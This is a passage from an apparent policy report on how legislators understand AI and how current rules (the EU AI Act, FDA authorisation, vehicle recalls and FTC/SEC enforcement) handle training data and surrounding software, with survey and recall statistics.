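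Similarly, a reader who has learned that bias comes from training data might worry less about a hand-coded system, which has no training data. But a written rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months could still discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. Advice on overseeing chatbots also transfers badly to agents. A clerk can check each answer from a chatbot before using it, but an agent may have taken twenty steps before anyone reviews its work. None of the 91 papers looked at an agentic system, although the sample favours older work because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

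The percentages are somewhat rough. A single flagged claim was enough to count against a whole paper. A second researcher reviewed every flag and removed 20 of 148 but could not add any, so the true rates may be higher. They may also be lower, because that reviewer knew a colleague had already flagged the claims and may have been inclined to agree. The study examined what scholars write, not whether officials act on it.

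### What legislators know

There is very little direct evidence about what legislators understand. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 American state legislators from December 2021, and 129 offices (about 2%) replied. Staff could answer for their member. Respondents reported how much they had heard about AI, but the survey did not test what they knew, and it ended before ChatGPT was released. Even then, 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately.

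For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. Between the surveys, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. So support for regulation grew much faster than officials could have learned what the rules should contain. But the officials were judging their own knowledge, all of them were local, and the second survey is more than three years old.

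The newest figures come from a small anonymous poll of 40 Ohio legislators in March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most respondents use AI in their legislative work, and that there was confusion over how to regulate it and who should do so. Using AI may not help them much with that, since regular chatbot users in the Searchlight survey were no better than other people at saying where chatbots' answers come from.

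None of these surveys asked lawmakers factual questions. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of what state committees have written about AI, used no interviews because state officials are difficult to recruit, and it acknowledges that their personal views remain unknown.

In July 2026 the staff of the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) sent legislators a memo that defined "narrow", "general" and "super" AI and cited explanatory pages on IBM's website. The memo also told them that experts disagree over whether general AI already exists. Lobby groups write for legislators too. The *State AI Policy Toolkit* from ALEC, a conservative organisation that supplies state legislators with model bills, recommends light regulation to keep America in the lead. This repeats the third story that the Senate witnesses told three years earlier.

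### The case that hype misdirects policy

The best-known version of the argument is O'Shaughnessy's (2023) *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. O'Shaughnessy argues that governments have limited attention, money and political capital, so spending them on a superintelligence that may never arrive leaves less for problems that already exist. The main example is the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. These covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they did not address the reliability of products the companies were already selling. At the first Senate hearing, Altman had similarly proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today".

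O'Shaughnessy also worries that fear of superintelligence might justify costly measures, such as harsher limits on chip exports to China or licences that small companies can't afford, and might move decisions into security forums such as the National Security Council, where civil-rights groups have no seat.

Hype can also help to sell bad products. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a memo for the University of Michigan, Coyne (2026) complains that companies use "AI" as a marketing term, and that many claims about a current product are really about what a future one might do. Coyne, then a master's student, lists questions for public bodies to ask sellers. Has anyone independent evaluated the tool? Where did the training data come from, and do they represent the people the organisation serves? Could the buyer try the tool first, or solve the problem with ordinary automation? These are good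 questions whatever one thinks of AI in general, and Watson for Oncology would have done badly on most of them.

The memo is much weaker on its other main claim, that AI was near the "peak of hype" in January 2026 and the gap between speculation and reality was at its widest. Coyne infers this from the amount of excitement and investment, and compares AI with the internet companies of the late 1990s, but nobody can identify a peak until the hype has declined. The gap also depends on what AI can do, which changed a lot in the following ten months.

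The third complaint is about blame. In *8 myths that are sabotaging modern AI governance*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Shafiabady says policy debates tend to treat AI either as a future threat to humanity or as a neutral tool, and that both views let organisations off too lightly. When software ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims, people have chosen the data, the goal and the acceptable rate of error, but "the algorithm" gets the blame. Shafiabady describes no cases to support this. On Shafiabady's account, a manager who thinks of AI as mere mathematics can also dodge responsibility just as well as one who thinks it has a mind.

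There is little evidence that talk about AI shifts blame from firms to machines. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording seemed to have little or no effect on whom readers held responsible for harm. Investigators of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe traced the car's behaviour to rules that people at the company had written, but they had the car's data and the power to demand answers, which a job applicant rejected by software does not have.

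### Doubts that have dated

O'Shaughnessy supported the policy argument with reasons to doubt that AI would improve quickly. Some looked strong in September 2023 but have held up poorly. One was that massive investment in self-driving cars had yet to pay off. Waymo's driverless taxis have since become a large service, although the company may still be a long way from earning its money back. Another was that scientists deserved the credit for AI's supposed discoveries, because people had recast the problems in a form that suited the machines. That was a fair description at the time, but it poorly fits some of the 2026 proofs, which were produced from a single prompt. O'Shaughnessy also expected AI to keep making up facts, as chatbots did this autumn when they gave voters wrong deadlines.

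The argument about limited attention can hold even if those doubts are mistaken. But as powerful systems become less speculative, preparing for them diverts less attention from existing products. A rule that covered only models beyond the 2023 frontier would have exempted the products available in 2023. If such a rule had been binding, it would now cover many products that people use every day.

A more sweeping kind of scepticism appears in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). The paper's case is that sixty years of AI have produced no runaway self-improvement and no machine that schemes against its makers, while job losses and concentrated power are plain to see, so people should lower their estimate of the danger by Bayes' rule. In that rule, a new observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

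P(observation | hypothesis true) / P(observation | hypothesis false)

The absence of AI disasters before 2025 is weak evidence about whether very capable AI would be dangerous. If only systems far more capable than those of the past could cause such disasters, we would expect none in the previous sixty years whether or not the danger is real, so their absence should barely change our estimate of the risk. A decade without disasters while very capable systems were in use would be much better evidence. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is much closer to runaway self-improvement than anything in the previous sixty years, though still short of it.

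Sharoff (2026) argues in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that sceptical claims age badly because sceptics describe the limits of current systems, leave out steady improvement, and focus more on trick questions than on ordinary use. Sharoff's example is Microsoft's 2018 claim that its translation software had matched professional translators. Critics showed that the test was flawed, but Sharoff writes that by 2025 the claim looked much more reasonable. Sharoff also thinks that enthusiasts and people who fear extinction from AI both overclaim. Some in both camps do, but a warning about future systems isn't an exaggeration of present ones.

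Underestimating AI harms governments too. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of local officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. By 2024, MyCity was giving business owners illegal advice. An official who believes that models only copy would probably worry about copyright and plagiarism, and might not consider an agent that files thousands of benefit claims on behalf of citizens. Rystrøm and colleagues mention a flood of such requests as a real possibility for public offices.

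### Whether one worry crowds out another

People who fear catastrophe from AI answer the charge of distraction by saying that governments can worry about two things at once. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) made this argument in response to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged everyone to stop talking about AI doomsday. At least one study has tested whether people can worry about both.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 on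 a five-point scale and ratings of its capacity to cause present harms by 0.18. In the third and largest experiment, the increases were 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.12 for present harms, but the increase for present harms could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

One result did point towards reading about extinction distracting people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment repeated the question with more people, and those who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 higher. Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not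 substitutes* treats the study as an example of a general pattern in which such worries don't compete, which seems about right for the public.

The survey result may not hold for a legislature. A person filling in a survey can raise every rating at once, but a committee with limited time has to choose among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and expertise.

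In 2025 American state legislatures considered more than 1,000 bills on AI, and 38 states passed about 100 laws, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. Most of the effort went into everyday matters such as how state agencies use AI and how to protect consumers and children. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, found bills on children's mental health and automated decisions alongside bills on worst-case catastrophes. Talk of extinction may have crowded out some other subjects in the states, but far from all of them.

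That doesn't settle what would have happened without such talk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because concern about present harms has sometimes grown alongside concern about extinction. But both grew just after ChatGPT arrived, which could have increased both even if they were competing for the same committee time. Records of how committees spent their hours before and after they took up catastrophic risks would be a better test. The best example on O'Shaughnessy's side is still a single case, the White House commitments of 2023.

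Some lawmakers have accepted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a UK House of Lords committee's view that fears for humanity's survival are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee added that it could not rule out a catastrophe, and that nobody had early-warning signs to watch for.

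### What the public wants

American voters seem to care about both kinds of risk. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, a favourite theme at the Senate hearings.

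Other polls this year point the same way:

- In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The October poll found 64% and 8%. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did.
- In May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation, as Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports for Fox News.
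- Nearly two-thirds of people in a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the Miami Herald reports.

Demand for regulation extends beyond people who are frightened of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative wanted more regulation, as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad and 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. The last figure is shaky because it comes from fewer than a hundred people, 7% of the 1,330 surveyed in February and March. Republicans were less keen on more regulation than the public as a whole, though 53% of them said the government had done too little.

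Polls like these give legislators a reason to act but don't help them draft laws. People can reasonably want AI under human control without knowing whether that calls for a licence, a test before sale or a person who checks each decision. Annenberg did ask who should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, which has so far left most of the work to the states.

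## What current rules ask about data and software

A legislature that wants to meet this demand for control has to decide what to regulate. For a sepsis alert, it could regulate the model, for instance by making the developer describe the training data. It could regulate the whole system, including the threshold and the software that delivers the alert. It could regulate a use, for example by requiring a test for any software that will be used in a hospital. Or it could regulate only what the seller says about the product. Governments have tried all four, with very different results for the training data and the surrounding software.

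The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can be used for many different tasks. The Act became law in 2024 and the EU amended it in July 2026, so older summaries are often wrong about which parts apply now.

### Data and software in high-risk systems

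The Act's most detailed duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these systems have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, an official text updated to July 2026, requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used and the people it will be used on. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must examine its assumptions about what the data measure and check the data for gaps and harmful biases.

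Much of this applies to Epic's first sepsis model. Epic trained it at three health systems and sold it to hospitals with different patients, a problem covered by the wording about settings. Epic also used billing codes as labels, which was an assumption about what the data measure. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the duty on settings corresponds to *d*, the difference between the two populations, and the duty on assumptions corresponds to λ, which grows when the two places label the same patient differently.

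A provider could comply with the wording of Article 10 and still build a bad alert. The antibiotic orders that leaked doctors' suspicions into Epic's model were real entries in patients' records, so a dataset that includes them can be representative, complete and free of errors. The harm came from the timing of the orders, which Article 10 does not mention.

The Commission's plain-language summary, printed above the legal text, omits a qualification and says the data must be "free of errors". No large collection of patient records meets that standard. The page warns that its summaries are not legally binding, but a busy official might read only the summary.

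For systems without a trained model, the Article 10 duties apply only to the test data. This is sensible for hand-coded software, because representative test cases can expose a discriminatory rule.

The surrounding software comes mainly under Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. It makes no difference whether people wrote the faulty part or a computer learned it. Uber's test car in Tempe had a working backup in Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had switched off. (The EU has separate laws for cars, so most of the Act's duties would not apply to one directly.)

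Resilience also covers changes in the data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects resilience with distribution shift and gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or look of the images a model receives.

Providers must also state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. For a sepsis alert, a single figure would be of little use to a hospital, because the share of alarms that are right varies so much between hospitals. Article 15 doesn't specify which measure to use, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

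Providers of systems that continue to learn after sale have a special duty to limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. A hospital that retrained a sepsis alert model on its own records every few years would have much the same problem, because the alerts can influence which patients later count as cases, but the duty may not cover this retraining.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

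The duties in Articles 10 and 15 don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Documents and training-data summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
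| Fines and other enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Late technical standards were the main reason for the delay. A standard would define what "sufficiently representative" means for a company in practice. Because there were no standards and national authorities were also behind schedule, the EU concluded that complying was more burdensome than it had expected.

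High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage companies from improving their products. A change as large as Epic's replacement of its first sepsis model would probably bring an old product under the Act, so a company in the same position after 2028 could avoid the duties by continuing to sell the worse version.

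The July amendments also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy, the one aimed most directly at misunderstanding. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU argued that the strict version didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

### What a compute threshold counts

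The rules for general-purpose models do apply. All providers of such models have some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more, including assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

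For a language model, engineers estimate the number of operations in the main stage of training as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and *N* then counts only those.) A model with 100 billion weights reaches 10²⁵ after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion weights after about 1.7 trillion. The threshold treats the two as equal, but they would probably have different strengths, since Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn a task from much rarer examples.

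*Recital 111*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, says that the total computation used to train a model includes computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data before release. It describes this total as only one of the relevant approximations of what the model can do.

The count of operations doesn't reflect the quality of the data. If the 34.4% saving that Gowtham and colleagues got from better-filtered text held for very large models, a model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on the older text would need about 0.8 × 10²⁵ on the better text, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities.

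The threshold does not count *inference* either, which is the computation a model uses when it answers a question or does a task. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them depend on training computation and none attaches a duty to inference. Extra reasoning before an answer can bring out knowledge that a model would otherwise leave unused, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on obscure facts. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a very capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using far more computation on inference.

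The harness is missing from the count too, although a bad one can make a good model fail most of its coding tasks.

But the Act also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training computation, using criteria that include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria are the closest the rules for models come to covering both data and software. Designation requires the Commission to gather evidence and decide case by case, though, while a developer can work out the number of training operations before training begins. Counting operations also avoids arguments over which benchmark and harness to use.

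According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor any other regulator has an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer used or whether the developer reported every training run.

### The public summary of training data

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including those that release their models openly, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the compulsory template, which has one section on the provider and the overall size and types of data, one on the sources, and one on processing, such as the removal of illegal content. For text taken from the web, the company must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. It must also disclose whether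 it trained the model on what people typed into its products.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

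The summary is mainly for people with legal rights in the data. A newspaper, for example, can use it to learn whether a developer scraped its site. It is much less useful for judging whether the model will be reliable, because a list of domains doesn't show how often a rare disease or a local court's deadline came up, or how much of that text remained after filtering. The FAQ's list of sources also omits the graded tasks used in reinforcement learning, which can account for much of a model's skill in mathematics and programming.

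Article 53 also requires a model's developer to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, which is probably more useful for this purpose. This could help with products like New York's MyCity chatbot, but the city would still have had to test the finished chatbot on city rules. Openly released models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk.

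### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medicine according to how it is used. Software that analyses a scan to diagnose a patient needs the agency's authorisation, while the same method applied to holiday photographs does not.

Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the end of 2025, 96.2% of them through this route. The 510(k) route doesn't require a new trial on patients. If the older product had little evidence behind it, the new one can also reach the market with little evidence, and so can the next product compared with it.

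Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, listed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They removed duplicates, which helps explain why their total is lower than 1,430. They then collected trial numbers from the FDA's summaries of the devices, ran automated searches of the medical literature, and read the trials' registry entries. They counted a trial as a test of patient outcomes only if its main measure mattered directly to patients, such as death, stroke, readmission to hospital or quality of life. Accuracy and saving staff time did not count.

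| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main measure was a patient outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and 3 measured the process of care. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Only 9 reported results for any subgroup of patients, such as women or older people, even though a model can do well on average and badly for one group.

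The count is probably too low. An FDA summary describes a device at the time of its authorisation, so it is unlikely to include a trial that started later. An automated search can also miss a paper that uses another name for the product. The study counted only the tests its method could find, so "actually tested" is too strong. But the true number would have to be more than 200 times higher for half of the devices to have this kind of evidence.

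Not every device needs a trial of that sort. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices, and software that measures the size of an organ on a scan does its job if the measurements are right. The benefit of a device that raises alarms, however, depends on how staff respond.

Neither Epic's first sepsis model nor Watson for Oncology went through FDA clearance, although Abulibdeh and colleagues cite both as warnings and describe Watson as FDA-cleared. A stricter 510(k) route would therefore not have caught either of these products, which are two of the best-known failures of medical AI. Because of the randomised study at MetroHealth, Epic's uncleared alert has better evidence about its effects on patients than nearly all of the cleared devices.

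### Clinical evidence and recalls

If clinical testing finds faults before a device goes on sale, untested devices should have more recalls. Two studies have looked for this pattern.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 (6.3%) of the devices, and 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

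Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 7.2% of those missing this information, and 2.6% of those with a study.

That is a threefold difference between devices with and without a study, but most of it disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. Missing information multiplied the recall rate by 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so it may have made no difference. They count a risk as raised when they are at least 80% sure of it, less than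 the usual 95%.

Hardware may explain some of the difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, but Lee and colleagues did not. If equipment makers are less likely to run clinical studies, some of the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues reported is due to the equipment.

On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model included problems reported after sale, such as errors in a device's output. If poor testing causes these problems and they lead to recalls, comparing devices with the same problems hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true effect could lie between the two estimates. Recalls also depend on how hard people look for faults, so a device with no recall may be safe or may have few users.

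Recall records do little to distinguish data faults from software faults. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), Chen, Teng and colleagues examined the causes that companies gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software was the cause of 46% of these recalls, compared with 9% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was "software design", with 68 recalls. The recorded causes include packaging mix-ups and expiry dates but not training data, so "software design" could mean a mistake in the code that displays a result, or a model that learned from the wrong patients.

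The FDA normally requires a new application for a significant change to a device, which is a poor fit for a model that should be retrained as patients change. In December 2024 the agency published final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. The plan can include adapting a model to a particular hospital, which seems to have been useful for sepsis alerts. By contrast, the EU's exemption for older systems could penalise improvements.

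### Judging a car by its driving

In the United States, a car company certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards and does not need the vehicle-safety regulator's approval before selling it. If the car turns out to have a safety defect, the company must recall it. The statute defines defects to include defects in performance, so the regulator can act on how a car drives without knowing why it drives that way.

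Recall rules suit driverless cars well because they apply whichever part of the system is at fault. Waymo didn't specify in its recall filings whether the fault was in a learned or a hand-written part, but it still had to provide a remedy. Such rules cover training data and surrounding software equally, and will still work if learned parts replace all the hand-written ones.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on incidents to reveal defects. Waymo's cars drove past school buses before anyone knew there was a defect. A regulator that doesn't know the cause of a defect also finds it harder to tell whether a remedy will work, and the safety agency is still asking whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked.

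Regulating a system by its behaviour alone also depends on failures that people can see, so it works better for cars than for medical alerts. A car that illegally passes a school bus does so in front of witnesses and cameras. But if a sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and somebody has to go through thousands of records to find a pattern.

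### False claims

The law on deceptive selling is much older than AI and applies to it unchanged. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment firms, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, have both used this law.

In March 2024 the SEC settled with Delphia, an investment adviser that had told clients its machine learning used their personal data to pick investments. The SEC said the firm had no such capability, and Delphia paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, settled the same day for $175,000.

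The FTC brought a case against DoNotPay because the company advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The FTC's final order, in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

Evolv Technologies sold AI scanners to schools with the promise that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The FTC's complaint against the company describes a school where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. The school changed the detection threshold to make the scanners more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. A buyer who understood the trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms would have asked for both rates at the same threshold. Evolv settled the case in November 2024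 and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

All of these cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the facts. The FTC has since become less willing to restrict AI tools for what their users might do. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, a writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. But unlike the other cases, which were about false claims, that one was about what the tool could do.

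Enforcement against false claims covers data and software only if the seller has made claims about them. It gives companies a reason to test their products before advertising them. But if a seller publishes no accuracy figure, the regulator has none to disprove, and a figure that is correct for the seller's test data can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data. The penalties in the Delphia and DoNotPay cases were also small.

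In Europe, a seller's description of an AI component's purpose also helps determine whether the high-risk rules apply. According to the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, a component of a product has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is meant only for convenience or efficiency.

### The four kinds of rule compared

Vehicle recalls and device authorisation both concern use, but they have separate rows here because authorisation comes before a product goes on sale and a recall comes after it causes trouble.

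| Rule attaches to | Example | Reaches training data? | Reaches surrounding software? | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | EU compute threshold and training summary | Sources, but hardly quality | Only if the Commission considers a model's tools | In force |
| System | Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | Starts in 2027 and 2028 |
| Use, before sale | FDA authorisation | Through testing, which is often thin | Through testing, which is often thin | In force |
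| Use, after sale | US vehicle recalls | Through behaviour | Through behaviour | In force |
| Claims | SEC and FTC cases | Only what the seller claims | Only what the seller claims | In force |

The rules that deal most directly with data and software have not yet taken effect. Until they do, the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which already apply, matter most for chatbots and agents and do little for a hospital or an employer that buys a system to make predictions.

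### The cost of local testing

Companies and hospitals have reasonable objections to a requirement to test every system where it will be used. The cost depends mostly on how rare the condition is. To estimate the share of cases that an alarm catches, a hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m*²

patients who have the condition, where *s* is the share the alarm catches and *m* is the margin of error that the hospital will accept, at 95% confidence. If the alarm catches 60% and a margin of 10 points is good enough, *n* is about 92. At Michigan, where 4.1% of patient encounters involved sepsis, that means about 2,250 encounters. At MetroHealth, where 1.8% did, it means about 5,100. A small hospital with MetroHealth's rate and 3,000 encounters a year would need about 20 months, and cutting the margin to 5 points would take four times as long. Somebody also has to decide which of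 the patients really had sepsis.

A large hospital group can do this without much trouble by running the alert silently for a while. A small hospital has too few sepsis cases to do it, and no one would have enough cases of a rare disease. Small hospitals would have to pool their results with similar hospitals, or rely on tests from a hospital whose patients resemble theirs. Trials of patient outcomes need far more patients, because researchers have to compare care with and without the device.

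Financial incentives also discourage testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that investors in medical start-ups reward FDA clearance more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. A company could then earn money from a device while paying for the study, which would be easier for a small firm than funding a trial before sale, but patients would bear some of the risk in the meantime.

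### Trade secrets

Developers object that a full description of their training data would help competitors. The Commission partly accepted this argument. To protect trade secrets, its template requires different levels of detail for different sources, and companies state the amount of data only in broad ranges. Regulators can request more information than the public sees, but must keep it confidential.

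The objection is strongest for large language models, because the choice and mixture of text is part of what makes one company's model better than another's. It is much weaker for systems that predict. A hospital buying a sepsis alert needs to know where the training patients came from, in which years, how the developer decided who had sepsis, and which inputs might reveal what the doctor already suspected, but it doesn't need the patients' records. For Epic's first model, the answers to the first three questions fit into two sentences, and hospitals could have used them to foresee much of the trouble that followed.

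### Rules that date

Any number in a law about AI is likely to go out of date quickly. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations reflects the technology of 2023, and in April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs use 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold. As more models pass it, a threshold meant for only the few most powerful will also cover ordinary ones.

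The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but in April it had not committed to doing so, and the text updated to July still has 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, so the motive for an update is not purely technical. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also support revising it. A higher threshold would keep pace with the most advanced models, but it would also stop covering models that were once considered risky and are no less capable now.

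President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Vague wording such as "sufficiently representative" lasts longer, because it will still make sense for whatever kind of model companies sell in 2035. But nobody can comply with it confidently until a standards body explains it, and the EU postponed the duties on data and software mainly because those explanations weren't ready. Companies need to know what a rule requires months before they start a training run or a hospital product, so rules that regulators can easily update are hard to plan for.
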